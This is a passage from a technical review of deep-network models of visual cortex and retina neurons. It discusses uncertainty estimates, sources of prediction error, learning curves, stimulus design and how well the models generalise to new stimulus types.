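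Wu, Valera and colleagues, in *Probabilistic neural transfer function estimation with Bayesian system identification*, tackled the uncertainty that comes from limited data. Instead of one value per weight, their network learns a Gaussian distribution for each weight, with a mean and a width. Drawing a value from every distribution gives a complete network, so one training run supplies as many networks as one wants. Training minimises

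$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\text{data}\mid w)\big]$$

where $q$ is the learned distribution and $p$ is a prior that favours weights near zero. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The first term therefore acts as a penalty and the second rewards accurate prediction.

The group used this to put error bars on a neuron's most exciting input (MEI), the image that produces the fitted network's highest response. They drew 100 networks for each neuron, computed an MEI from each, and measured how much every pixel varied. In one of two mouse V1 datasets, with 161 neurons and 4,000 training images, the variation shrank as the network received more data. With 40% of the data, the method predicted up to 9% better than a single network with L1 and L2 penalties, and with all of it, about equally well.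 The group also showed the network 40 neurons' MEIs from earlier work that had been verified in animal experiments. For 37 of these neurons, the neuron's own MEI produced more than 80% of the highest predicted response.

However, the error bars are too narrow. On the first dataset, the 90% intervals contained the recorded response less than 90% of the time. Wu, Valera and colleagues suggest that the cause is an unsuitable prior or noise model. Another likely cause is $\beta$, which they set to 0.1 because that gave the best predictions. This has the same effect as counting every recorded response ten times, which makes the network more certain than the data justify. Separate Gaussians for each weight also cannot represent a trade-off between weights. For two features with a correlation of 0.99, as in the earlier even-split example, the best separate Gaussians are about seven times narrower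 than the true uncertainty of each weight.

The group also mapped the pixels in which the average of the 100 MEIs differed significantly from zero. The result of such a test depends on the number of draws, which the researcher can choose freely. With 100 draws, a pixel whose average is only 0.3 standard deviations from zero is significant, although its sign is reversed in 38% of the networks. The share of draws in which a pixel keeps its sign would be a better guide to whether a faint patch in the receptive field is real.

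## Why prediction stays limited after regularisation

Averaging several networks removes much of the variation between seeds, and a well-chosen penalty suppresses much of the fitted noise. But even the best networks leave part of the stimulus-driven response unexplained when they predict responses to new images of the same kind as the training images. This gap used to be far wider. Olshausen and Field estimated that neuroscientists did not know what 85% of V1 was doing. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists their reasons: nonlinear responses, low spike rates, neurons that are hard to record, and models that accounted for little variance. Larger recordings and deep networks have since narrowed the gap, but by how much depends on the metric.

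### Current scores

The table collects results from 2025 and 2026.

| Network | Test recording | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, four layers | mouse V1, natural images | FEV, reliable neurons only | 0.73 |
| Du and colleagues, two layers | macaque V1, Cadena and colleagues' data | FEV, reliable neurons only | 0.56 |
| foundation model | mouse visual cortex, natural video | correlation divided by the noise ceiling | 0.58 to 0.76 |
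| small convolutional network in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* | V1 of freely moving mice, video | correlation per neuron | 0.53 |
| OmniMouse | SENSORIUM 2022, images only | single-trial correlation | 0.37 |
| OmniMouse | SENSORIUM 2022, images and behaviour | single-trial correlation | 0.45 |
| OmniMouse | SENSORIUM 2023, video | single-trial correlation | 0.33 |

The foundation model comes from *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. Its core was trained on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. The scores in the table are medians across neurons for 14 recordings from another animal, averaging 42 minutes each. Networks trained on only one of these recordings scored 0.48 to 0.65.

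OmniMouse, the large model that Willeke and colleagues trained on 323 sessions, improved on two of the winning scores from the three SENSORIUM tracks (0.33, 0.45 and 0.29) and matched the third. On the 2023 data, it beat the winner even when trained only on the competition's ten mice, although it could also learn from stretches that span two videos, which earlier entrants could not.

A single-trial correlation of 0.37 and an FEV of 0.73 may describe similar models. If a network's predictions have the right scale, the square of its single-trial correlation equals its FEV times the share of the neuron's variance that the stimulus causes. A correlation of 0.37 therefore corresponds to an FEV of 0.68 for a neuron in which that share is 20%, and 0.46 for one in which it is 30%. Willeke and colleagues leave out any correction for the noise ceiling so that they can compare very different tasks on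 one scale, which makes their scores hard to compare with FEV.

### Four kinds of remaining error

Let $f(x)$ be a neuron's mean response to image $x$ over many showings. An architecture can come only so close to $f$ even with ideal weights. Call that closest function $f_A$. A fit to one recording gives $\hat f$, and $\bar f$ is the average of such fits over many imaginary repeats of the whole recording. The response $y$ on a new trial then differs from the prediction by

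$$y-\hat f = \underbrace{(\bar f-\hat f)}_{\text{estimation variance}} + \underbrace{(f_A-\bar f)}_{\text{regularisation bias}} + \underbrace{(f-f_A)}_{\text{architecture}} + \underbrace{(y-f)}_{\text{causes outside the input}}$$

For a linear readout on fixed features, the mean squares of the four parts add up exactly. In a deep network they add up only roughly, and the second part also includes any failure of training to find good weights. The last part covers everything that changes the response to the same image, including running, pupil size, eye position, attention, the activity of other neurons and randomness in the firing itself.

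The 900-weight filter can illustrate the split. Suppose that 0.2 of the neuron's stimulus-driven variance of 1 comes from something no linear filter can capture, and that the noise variance is 4 as before. The penalty shrinks all weights by the same factor.

| Images | Share of each least-squares weight kept | Estimation variance | Regularisation bias | Architecture | FEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
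| 12,600 | 100% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 12,600 | 73% (best) | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 12,600 | 40% | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 50,400 | 91% (best) | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

A stronger penalty lowers the estimation variance but raises the regularisation bias. Tuning finds the strength that minimises their sum, which is 0.22 for the shorter recording. The 0.20 error due to the architecture is the same at every strength. A recording four times as long cuts the minimum sum to 0.07, partly because the best penalty is then weaker. A different kind of penalty, which favours weights closer to the neuron's true ones, could also lower the sum, as L1 did for the sparse filter.

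Modelling causes of neural activity other than the stimulus affects the two metrics very differently. Suppose running and arousal produce one of the four units of noise variance, and the network receives both as inputs and learns their effect perfectly. FEV for the stimulus-driven part rises only from 0.58 to 0.62, because slightly less unexplained noise affects the fit. The share of single-trial variance that the network predicts rises from 12% to 32%.

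### Diagnosing a fitted network

Researchers can separate the parts by changing one thing at a time and measuring the score on held-out images.

| Change | If the score improves | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| more images for the same neurons | estimation variance was part of the error, along with the bias of the penalty that controlled it | this network has nearly all the data it can use |
| more neurons, same images | the shared core had too little data | the data already determine the core, or the added neurons use other features |
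| a larger network or a less restricted readout | the architecture could not express the function | it could, or the recording is too short to fit the extra weights |
| a weaker penalty | the bias outweighed the variance that the penalty prevented | the penalty was not too strong |
| behaviour or other neurons as extra inputs | the input left out a cause of the response | the measured variables matter little, or the metric averages their effect away |

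These readings hold only if researchers retune the penalty for each network size and recording length. With a fixed penalty, a larger network may do worse because it needs a stronger one, and a longer recording may seem to add little because the penalty is now too strong. A large gap between training and validation scores usually indicates overfitting. If both scores are low and close together, either the network cannot express part of the neuron's response or the penalty suppresses it.

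The third row is the easiest to misread because extra capacity may improve accuracy only when there are enough images to use it. A flat curve of accuracy against network size is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers repeat the comparison with more data.

Prediction sometimes stops improving whatever regularisation is used. If the metric is a single-trial correlation, the network may already predict as much as its inputs allow. FEV subtracts trial-to-trial variability, so missing inputs alone cannot keep it below 1. A plateau in FEV at, say, 0.7 therefore suggests either a wrong noise estimate or a restriction that every tested network shares. For example, if each neuron's readout can use features from only one point but the neuron combines signals from two, cores of different sizes will all stop at the same score.

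### Published learning curves

Du and colleagues provide the fullest set of curves for V1. They varied the depth of their own network and of the SENSORIUM competition's baseline network, which has a Gaussian readout, and fitted both to the same recordings from six mice.

| Convolutional layers | FEV, Du and colleagues' network | FEV, SENSORIUM baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
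| 3 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The two networks differ mainly in the readout, so the right-hand column alone doesn't show that mouse V1 needs three or four stages of processing. Du and colleagues let each neuron pool over an area, typically 10 to 25 degrees of the visual field, and found that this wider pooling explains most of their network's advantage. The baseline's Gaussian readout uses a single point for each neuron, and each added layer widens the region that point covers. The baseline's extra depth therefore probably made up for its narrow readout.

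They then fixed the design at two layers, with 16 filters in the first and 320 in the second, and varied the data. More training images raised accuracy substantially, while fitting more neurons together made almost no difference. By the diagnosis above, part of the remaining error is estimation variance in weights that neurons do not usefully share. The small effect of adding neurons surprised the researchers, who had expected shared layers to reduce overfitting. With about 30,000 images, however, each neuron's own responses may be enough to fit the layers, and data from other neurons add little if those neurons use different second-layer features. A network fitted to a single neuron did slightly worse than one fitted to the population, but the difference vanished when the single-neuron network started from first-layer filters learned from all the neurons.

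The earlier best FEV for mouse V1, on a different dataset, was 0.44. Du and colleagues credit their improvement to more images and a calcium indicator with a cleaner signal, both of which reduce estimation variance, and to their correction for eye movements. Data also limited the models of the macaque recordings. The deeper networks overfitted, and the researchers had to double the L2-like penalty on the convolutional layers for three-layer networks and triple it for four-layer ones. Their two-layer network still explained six points more than the best model of Cadena and colleagues on the same responses, so part of what that model had left unexplained was due to its design.

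Recording time matters similarly for video. The foundation study fitted networks to seven portions of each new mouse's data, from 4 to 76 minutes. Networks trained only on the one mouse needed more than an hour of data to exceed a median normalised correlation of 0.65 in all four mice. With the pretrained core, less than half an hour was enough, a reduction similar to what Lurz and colleagues found for images. Training with the Poisson loss gave 9.6% better accuracy than squared error, whereas letting the first layers filter over time as well as space added only 0.88%.

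Willeke and colleagues trained networks of 5, 20 and 80 million parameters on nested collections of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 323 sessions and tested them all on the same seven mice. Accuracy rose with the number of sessions at every network size. Larger networks outperformed smaller ones only above a minimum amount of data, and their lead grew with more data. With all 323 sessions, accuracy improved up to 80 million parameters, but at 300 million the loss levelled off or the network overfitted.

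In one task, the network predicted the next second of activity from the video and one second of past activity. The 5-million-parameter network scored 0.25 with eight sessions and 0.32 with 323, a gain of about 0.013 per doubling of the data. The added sessions contained no more data for the test neurons, so this gain came from the parts of the network that all neurons share. Going from 5 to 300 million parameters on the full dataset raised the score from 0.32 to 0.34, a gain of about 0.003 per doubling.

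The group concludes that such models have enough capacity but too little data. Without a noise ceiling, the levelling-off of accuracy as networks grow could also mean that the predictions were nearly as good as the inputs allow. This seems unlikely for the tasks with video, where the 80-million-parameter network was still improving beyond 100 sessions. But the group suspects that its videos lacked diversity, in which case new kinds of scene would help more than further sessions with similar videos. Gokce and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretrained networks, whose accuracy saturates with pretraining but keeps rising with neural data.

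### Running, pupil size, eye position and other neurons

Most recent networks for awake mice take some of the animal's behaviour as input. The SENSORIUM data include running speed, pupil size and its rate of change, and the position of the pupil's centre. One method turns each of these numbers into a constant image and adds it to the stimulus as an extra channel. *V1T* instead feeds them through a small network in every transformer block, which adjusts the image features to the animal's state. On a second dataset, with coloured images and 1,000 neurons from each of ten mice, V1T's advantage over the convolutional network was 19.1%, larger than on the SENSORIUM data.

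Eye position changes which part of the image falls on a neuron's receptive field, so it needs separate treatment. Many networks include a "shifter", a tiny network that uses the pupil's position to shift all readout positions together on each trial. The foundation model traces rays from the screen to the eye to reconstruct what the mouse saw. Du and colleagues instead tracked the pupil during the experiment and moved the images sideways with it.

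The measured benefit of these inputs varies widely. Removing the eye-position module from the foundation model lowered its accuracy by 2.3%, and removing the module for running and pupil size lowered it by 2.8%. In the SENSORIUM 2022 competition, the winner scored 0.33 in the track without behavioural data and 0.45 in the track with them, or 11% and 20% of single-trial variance. The tracks used different mice, so behaviour may not account for the whole difference. The metric probably explains much of the discrepancy between the foundation model and competition results. Normalised correlation usually compares predictions with responses averaged over repeats, and the effects of running and arousal on single trials largely cancel in the average.

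Other neurons carry information about the animal's state that no camera records. Given the activity of 256 simultaneously recorded neurons and no stimulus, the 80-million-parameter OmniMouse predicted the remaining neurons with a single-trial correlation of 0.29. Adding the video raised this to 0.37. The model also estimated running speed from neural activity with a correlation of 0.75 and pupil size with 0.76, so these recordings contain a good deal of information about the mouse's state.

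The 0.29 reflects the shared stimulus as well as hidden causes, because the 256 neurons were responding to the same video. Predicting a neuron's response from its recorded neighbours also does not help with in silico experiments. A researcher who presents an invented image to the network has no such recordings and must rely on the stimulus-driven part. Attention is even harder to include, because researchers can observe it only indirectly. Pupil size follows arousal, but a shift of attention from one part of the screen to another may leave no trace in the measured variables.

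### Small networks that match large ones

Small networks often predict V1 responses as well as large ones, which suggests that capacity is not what limits prediction. Du and colleagues' minimodels keep the 16 first-layer filters of the population network and fit a separate second layer to each neuron, with a sparsity penalty that removes unneeded feature maps. The minimodels kept an average of 32 maps for mouse neurons and seven for macaque neurons. Their FEV was 0.71 for mouse and 0.56 for macaque, the same as for the population network with 320 second-layer maps.

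The whole population shared the 320 maps. Applying a sparsity penalty to the readout of the population network lowered its accuracy, because different neurons use different features and a shared layer has to contain all of them. A network can therefore be too small for a population even when it is far larger than any one neuron requires.

David, Norman-Haignere and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in hearing. In *Convolutional neural networks describe encoding subspaces of local circuits in auditory cortex*, they fitted a convolutional network to responses in ferret A1 and calculated, at every moment of the sound, the linear filter that best approximated the network's behaviour near that sound. For a typical neuron, two to ten filters captured 90% of the variation among these local filters. A new model fitted to the sound's projection onto those few filters predicted the firing rate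 nearly as well as the full network.

The compact model of Nguyen and colleagues goes further. Apart from its one filter it has nine parameters:

- six for the position, shape and weight of the receptive field
- two for the output curve
- one that moves the neuron between a simple cell, which is sensitive to the exact position of an edge, and a complex cell

The model predicted complex cells less well than simple cells. Part of this difference was due to trial noise, because complex cells responded less reliably and correcting for the noise ceiling narrowed the gap. The difference therefore can't be attributed entirely to one filter being too few for complex cells.

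Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020), in *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4*, used compressed networks because it is hard to describe a neuron by a few filters when its model has hundreds. Du and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that smaller models than expected may also do well in V4.

These results make it unlikely that the remaining error in V1 comes from too few weights, but it could still come from missing operations. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* gives an example from Cadena and colleagues' 166 macaque neurons. A subunit model, which sums the outputs of several simple filters, predicted these neurons less well than the best deep network. Adding divisive normalisation, which divides each filter's output by the activity of other filters, closed about half of the gap. A large and a small network that both score 0.56 may lack another such operation,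 so their agreement does not show that 0.56 is the limit.

Compact models also depend on the large ones in practice. The minimodels reuse the first layer of a network fitted to all the neurons, and David and colleagues' filters come from the network they replace. A small model will therefore probably miss any stimulus feature that the large network failed to learn.

### High-contrast images

When estimation variance dominates and recording time is fixed, experimenters can still choose images that reveal more per trial. *High-contrast "gaudy" images improve the training of deep neural network models* starts from a result for linear models. If pixels are uncorrelated and $s_k$ is the sum of squares of pixel $k$ over the images shown so far, one more image $x$ lowers the total squared error of the weights by

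$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_k x_k^2/s_k^2}{1+\sum_k x_k^2/s_k}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The gain is largest for images that strongly drive the pixels, or more generally the patterns, that have varied least. Suppose a fine pattern has $s = 10$. Its weight has an error of $0.100\,\sigma^2$. One more image with that pattern at contrast 1 lowers this to $0.091\,\sigma^2$, and at contrast 3 to $0.053\,\sigma^2$. For a coarse pattern with $s = 1{,}000$, even contrast 3 changes the error only from $0.00100\,\sigma^2$ to $0.00099\,\sigma^2$. The responses do not appear in the formula, so the experimenter can choose the images before the recording begins.

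Gaudy images apply this idea crudely. Each colour value in a photograph becomes 255 if it is above the photograph's mean and 0 if it is below, which leaves at most eight colours and very strong edges.

The study tested gaudy images on simulated responses, taken from 100 units in the middle of a network trained to recognise objects. The model passed features from a different recognition network, ResNet50, through a trainable readout with three convolutional layers. It received 500 images in each of 30 simulated sessions. Training on half gaudy and half ordinary images gave better predictions for new ordinary photographs than training on ordinary images alone, sometimes by a wide margin. It also gave better predictions than training on gaudy images alone, which differ too much from the test photographs. The benefit held when the responses came from any of three different networks. It was at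 least as large as the benefit of active learning, in which an algorithm picks each new batch of images during training. Blurring the gaudy images reduced the benefit, so their sharp edges contributed to it.

A linear readout from ResNet50 did not improve with gaudy images, although the theory is about linear models. The study's explanation is that the true relation between features and responses is not linear. Most models with a pretrained core use a linear readout, so the method would mainly help networks that train more than a readout.

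The benefit could be smaller with real neurons. The formula assumes the same amount of noise for every image, but the strong responses that gaudy images are meant to produce would also be noisier. Neurons in visual cortex also saturate and adjust their sensitivity to contrast. The study leaves open whether they respond differently to gaudy and ordinary images. If they do, training on a mixture could distort predictions for ordinary photographs. An experimenter could check by showing both kinds of image in one session, fitting one network to a mixture and another to the same number of ordinary trials, and comparing their predictions on repeated ordinary photographs.

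## Prediction for new kinds of stimuli

Most of the scores so far describe predictions for in-distribution stimuli, meaning test images of the same kind as the training images. In silico experiments usually use stimuli of other kinds, called out-of-distribution. For example, researchers train a network on photographs or natural video and then show it gratings, moving dots, geometric shapes or algorithmically synthesised images.

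Cadena and colleagues presented their network with Gabor patches that varied in orientation, stripe width and stripe position, and used its predicted responses to place each of the 166 neurons on a scale from simple to complex. The deep networks' advantage over the hand-built filter bank did not depend on a neuron's place on this scale or on how sharply it was tuned to orientation. The researchers concluded that the nonlinearity missing from older models may be common to most V1 neurons. But they took the tuning curves from the network and did not check them in the monkeys. Bian and colleagues tested their V4 twin with 225 outline shapes and a set of textures from an earlier monkey experiment. That experiment had found separate groups of neurons for outlines and textures, so its recordings offer at least a rough check on the twin, though they came from different animals.

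### How a penalty sets the response to a grating

Suppose a neuron responds equally to coarse stripes and to stripes ten times as fine when both have the same contrast, so that both patterns have a true weight of 1. In natural images, power falls roughly with the square of spatial frequency, so the fine pattern varies only about a hundredth as much as the coarse one. An L2 penalty that keeps 95% of the coarse weight then keeps only 16% of the fine weight. An L1 penalty that keeps 95% of the coarse weight removes the fine weight altogether. Leaving trial noise aside, the two fits have these scores:

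| Test stimuli | FEV with L2 | FEV with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| natural images | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| white noise, in which both patterns vary equally | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| fine gratings only | 0.29 | 0 |

Both networks look almost perfect on a validation set of natural images, which could hardly distinguish them. Yet one predicts a weak response to fine gratings and the other predicts none, and the penalty alone causes this difference. In the earlier example of two features that always occur together, the images contained no information about how to split the weight. Here they contain a little, but not enough to outweigh the penalty.

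### Five image types in macaque V1

Cadena and colleagues fitted separate networks to the photographs and to each of the four kinds of texture made from them, then tested every network on all five types. Training on any one type gave about the same accuracy on all of them, both for the VGG-based model and for the network trained only on neurons. The simplest textures match a photograph's statistics only over regions smaller than a V1 receptive field, and they look more like noise than like a scene. Networks trained on them still predicted responses to photographs as well as networks trained on photographs did, which surprised the researchers.

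The five image types were probably too similar to make this a hard test. Every texture reproduced at least the fine-scale statistics of a photograph, so the balance of coarse and fine contrast was probably similar in all five. All the images were grey, covered the same two degrees of the visual field and appeared for 60 milliseconds in a random sequence. The set contained no gratings, isolated bars or white noise. The networks also explained only about half of the explainable variance, and they could have transferred well by capturing only what the five types have in common. The result is good evidence that a V1 model does not need the objects and long contours of natural scenes in its training images, but weak evidence about how well it would predict responses to gratings.

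### White noise and movies in the primate retina

A harder test uses stimuli whose spectra differ from those of the training stimuli. McIntosh and colleagues found that networks trained on white noise predicted salamander responses to natural scenes better than linear-nonlinear models did, though this does not mean the predictions were accurate. Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional neural network models of the primate retina reveal adaptation*, found that neither linear-nonlinear models nor convolutional networks transferred accurately between white noise and naturalistic movies. The receptive fields had a more pronounced surround under the movies than under white noise.

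Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026) transferred only the spatial filter of their linear-nonlinear models and refitted the rest. The table shows the loss in performance for each cell type, compared with a model trained entirely on the test stimulus. All values are correlations to average.

| Cell type | White noise, trained on white noise | Loss with a filter from movies | Movies, trained on movies | Loss with a filter from white noise |
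|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF midget | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| OFF parasol | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| ON parasol | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| large OFF | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

The small losses on movies do not show that the filters were nearly the same, because errors in fine detail barely change the score on natural stimuli, as in the striped example. The test was also more lenient than an in silico experiment, which gives no chance to refit the temporal filter and output curve to the new stimulus.

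Vystrčilová and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to adaptation in the cells. If they are right, no fixed filter can suit both stimuli, and neither more data nor a better penalty would help. They trained without a penalty, so an explicit regulariser cannot have caused the differences. Their models assumed that each filter was a difference of two Gaussians, but a second set with 225 freely fitted pixels per spatial filter showed the same stronger surround under movies. They note that a third, shared probe stimulus would ideally separate a real change in the cell from a difference in how well each stimulus reveals its receptive field, but their recordings did not include one.

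The order of presentation may explain why V1 networks transferred so much better. The retinal experiments used long stretches of white noise followed by long stretches of movie, which gave the cells time to adapt to each. In Cadena and colleagues' V1 experiment, the images changed every 60 milliseconds.

### Lighting outside the training range

Fitted networks can also fail when only the brightness of the stimulus changes. Idrees and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network similar to that of McIntosh and colleagues on ganglion cell responses under one lighting condition, and it clearly failed to generalise to others. Photoreceptors adjust their sensitivity to the ambient light, and a network trained at only one light level has no data from which to learn that adjustment. The group therefore built a biophysical model of photoreceptor adaptation into the network's first layer, which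 improved its predictions under large changes in lighting.

### Synthesised images in V4

Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, measured the loss in V4 recordings from three macaques. The ordinary images were 640 grey pictures of rendered objects on unrelated photographic backgrounds. The synthetic images were abstract patterns of curves and textures that an algorithm had generated to excite particular recording sites, or to excite one site while suppressing others. The monkeys saw each image 31 to 51 times, so trial noise had little effect on the scores. Ren and Bashivan took features from 38 image-recognition networks, fitted readouts to the ordinary images and predicted the responses to both sets.

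When predictions used features from ResNet50, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses exceeded 0.6 at 85% of sites for ordinary images, but at only 38% for synthetic ones. The correlation was below 0.4 at 40% of sites for synthetic images and at none for ordinary images. Across networks, scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 for ordinary images and from 0.35 to 0.61 for synthetic ones.

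When Ren and Bashivan fitted the readout to the synthetic images instead, it predicted responses to synthetic images better but responses to ordinary images hardly at all. The frozen features could therefore describe the responses to either set, but each set needed different weights. The best layer also differed between the two sets. For many sites, the first layer of ResNet50 predicted responses to ordinary images almost as well as the best layer did, while later layers transferred much better to synthetic images. On average, the layer that best predicted responses to synthetic images came 1.29 layers after the one that was best for ordinary images, so a researcher who chooses a layer by its score on ordinary images will often choose one that transfers badly.

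Models with nearly the same score could also disagree about individual images. For each site, Ren and Bashivan picked five models whose scores differed by no more than 2% and correlated their predictions image by image. The correlations varied widely.

The synthetic images are a particularly severe test. A search for the highest predicted response tends to select images whose responses the model overestimates, because an overestimate makes an image more likely to be chosen. The images came from a model based on AlexNet, an early recognition network, so other networks that share its errors would also predict the responses to them badly. The test is still relevant to researchers who synthesise stimuli with a digital twin, because they run the same kind of search.

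### Unfamiliar photographs in inferior temporal cortex

The loss in accuracy can be large even when every stimulus is a photograph. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) showed 8,233 different images to seven monkeys over 109 sessions and recorded mostly from the inferior temporal cortex. They measured five simple attributes of the images: contrast, hue, saturation, intensity and colour temperature. For each attribute, they trained readouts on three-quarters of a session's images and tested them on the quarter with the highest values. They repeated this with the lowest quarter and with a band in the middle, and compared the results with those for a random quarter. The readouts used ridge regression on frozen features from eight recognition networks.

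Madan and colleagues report the squared, noise-corrected correlation on the held-out images as a fraction of its value on the random quarter. For the highest quarters, this fraction ranged from 0.2, for highly saturated images with a vision transformer, to 0.66, for images of high colour temperature with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. The fraction was not close to 1 for any network on any attribute. Part of the drop may come from using correlation as the measure. A quarter chosen for high saturation varies less in saturation than a random quarter, and correlation falls when the responses vary less, even if the prediction errors are no larger.

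The group then looked for a way to predict the loss in accuracy in advance. They used the features of a recognition network to measure the distance from each test image to its most similar training image, and averaged these distances over the test set. Accuracy tended to be lower when the average distance was greater, with a rank correlation of −0.45 across all the attribute tests. This correlation is too weak to forecast the score of a single experiment, but a researcher could use the distance to check whether a planned set of in silico stimuli lies far from anything shown in the recording.

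New stimuli can also reverse a ranking of models. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* compared AlexNet with a vision transformer as models of human visual cortex. On ordinary images, AlexNet did better in lower visual areas and the transformer in higher ones, by at most 10% of the explainable variance. On synthetic images, the transformer did better in both, by up to 25%. These are fMRI data rather than recordings of single neurons, but the comparison shows that a test on ordinary images may reveal little about which model to trust.

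### The foundation model on stimuli it had never seen

The most favourable evidence comes from mouse visual cortex. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* reports how well the networks fitted to its four test mice predicted responses to five types of stimulus absent from all training:

- static natural images
- drifting Gabor patches
- flashing dots with blurred edges
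- pink noise (noise with more power in coarse patterns) that moved in different directions
- clouds of dots, some of which moved together

On all five types, networks with the pretrained core predicted better than networks trained on one mouse alone, and they needed less video from the new mouse. For drifting Gabors, networks with the pretrained core reached a median normalised correlation above 0.55 after 16 minutes of video, while networks trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour to match it. The pretrained networks scored roughly 0.1 lower on the Gabors than on natural video with the same amount of data, a far smaller drop than in V4. Pink noise, at least, is also an easier test than white noise, because its power is concentrated in coarse patterns, as in natural scenes.

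The study then compared tuning in the network with tuning in the animal, which few studies have done on this scale. The researchers showed the moving noise and the flashing dots to three mice, recorded about 30,000 neurons in four visual areas, and presented the same stimuli to the fitted networks. The strength of tuning to orientation and direction agreed closely between animal and network. The preferred orientation differed by a median of 7 degrees for the 43% of neurons that were at least moderately orientation-selective in the network, and by 4 degrees for the most selective 11%. Unrelated orientations would differ by a median of 45 degrees. For neurons with strong spatial tuning, the preferred locations in animal and network were about 2 degrees of visual angle apart, though most neurons showed only weak spatial tuning to the dots.

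The study concludes that experimenters can measure such tuning in an accurate, validated network and use the animal's time for something else. The evidence supports this for orientation, direction and position. It does not extend to surround suppression, which the comparison left out and on which networks trained from different seeds had differed strongly.

A smaller result is consistent with this. In *Generalizing deep neural network model captures the functional organization*, Akhmetali, Qiu and colleagues (2024) fitted a network to the responses of retinal axon endings in the mouse superior colliculus, a midbrain area that receives input from the eye. The network was trained on natural movies but also predicted responses to a moving bar and to a chirp, a light whose flicker changes over time. Its predicted map of direction- and orientation-tuned endings resembled recent experimental findings.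 The researchers call such generalisation a precondition for systematic in silico studies.

### Closed-loop tests

Closed-loop tests take a network's prediction back to the animal. Experimenters usually test a neuron's most exciting input.

1. Fit the network to the neuron's responses.
2. Start from a random image $x$ and change every pixel in the direction that raises the predicted response $\hat r$, that is, $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x \hat r(x)$ with a small step size $\eta$. Rescale the image to a fixed contrast after each step and repeat until the response stops rising.
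3. Show the final image and some control images to the same animal and record from the same neuron.

These tests often succeed. The synthetic images in Ren and Bashivan's data came from such an experiment, and many drove their target sites in V4 more strongly than the ordinary images did. Ren and Bashivan note that models of this kind have been used to induce intended patterns of activity in single neurons and small populations. In the mouse retina, *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* fitted a network to the responses of 8,388 cells to ultraviolet and green footage of natural scenes, then searched for the stimulus that would most excite each cell type. The search led to a type of ganglion cell selective for colour contrast.

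If a synthesised image drives the neuron strongly, the network has found a direction in image space along which the response rises steeply. This is a demanding test, because the search covers a vast number of possible images, most of which would have little effect on the neuron. The result is much weaker evidence about the rest of the response function. In the striped example, the neuron's best image at a fixed contrast contains coarse and fine stripes in equal parts. The image synthesised from the L2 network would drive the neuron to 81% of this maximum. The L1 network's image has no fine stripes but would still reach 71%. A photograph of the same contrast would usually do far worse, because most of its contrast lies in patterns that don't affect the neuron. Both networks would therefore pass the test, although the L1 network wrongly predicts that the neuron does not respond to fine gratings.

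The V4 data show the same gap in real neurons. The synthetic images drove their target sites effectively, but for two-fifths of the sites the ResNet50 model poorly predicted how responses differed among these images. A closed-loop test of the peak would also miss the distorted tuning of strongly penalised networks, because pulling all responses towards the mean doesn't change which image is best. To test the shape of a tuning curve, an experimenter has to record responses at intermediate points, for example by rotating the best image in steps or lowering its contrast, and compare the whole curve with the prediction. Ren and Bashivan also suggest testing models with "controversial" stimuli, which researchers generate to tell models apart. A fine grating would be one in the striped example.

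Some studies test new stimuli only on the model, without showing them to the animal. *Letting the neural code speak* used digital twins of 438 V1 and 205 V4 neurons to screen 1.2 million photographs, and selected the 15 predicted to excite each neuron most and the 15 predicted to excite it least. A language model turned captions of these images into a short description of what the neuron prefers, and an image generator drew new pictures from the description. For 96.1% of the V4 neurons, these pictures reached predicted responses above the 95th percentile of natural images, compared with about 10% for random photographs. Pictures meant to suppress the neuron worked for 97.6% of V4 neurons but for only 56% in V1. All these responses came from the same twins that had selected the photographs. The test therefore measures how well a short description summarises the twin, and it cannot detect the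 twin's errors. Showing even a sample of the pictures to the monkeys would reveal such errors.

### Varied stimuli, pretrained cores and built-in operations

One remedy is to train on the kinds of stimuli that the in silico experiment will use. In the striped example, the L2 penalty keeps 16% of the fine weight when all 1,800 training images are natural. Replacing 100 of them with fine gratings as strong as the coarse pattern increases that share to 55% and FEV on fine gratings from 0.29 to 0.80. The coarse weight hardly changes. *A Virtual Retina for Studying Population Coding* (2013) used a version of this design. It fitted linear-nonlinear models to 492 mouse ganglion cells using both white noise and natural scenes, then tested them on drifting gratings and new natural scenes.

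The mixture of training images matters, because Ren and Bashivan's readouts, when fitted to only one kind of image, failed to generalise to the other in either direction. But recording time limits how many kinds an experiment can include, and Madan and colleagues point out that neuroscience cannot collect images by the billion as computer vision does. If neurons adapt to each stimulus, as the retinal results suggest, a network with fixed filters can at best learn a compromise between the conditions.

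A pretrained core adds variety without extra recording time, but how well it transfers depends on what it was trained on. The mouse core, which was trained on neurons, transferred well, whereas the frozen recognition networks used for V4 and inferior temporal cortex did not. In Ren and Bashivan's comparison, networks trained on 400 million captioned images or 3.5 billion Instagram photographs predicted V4 no better than ones trained on about a million labelled photographs. A network's accuracy at recognising unusual images, such as sketches or corrupted photographs, also did not indicate how well it would predict neurons' responses to synthetic images.

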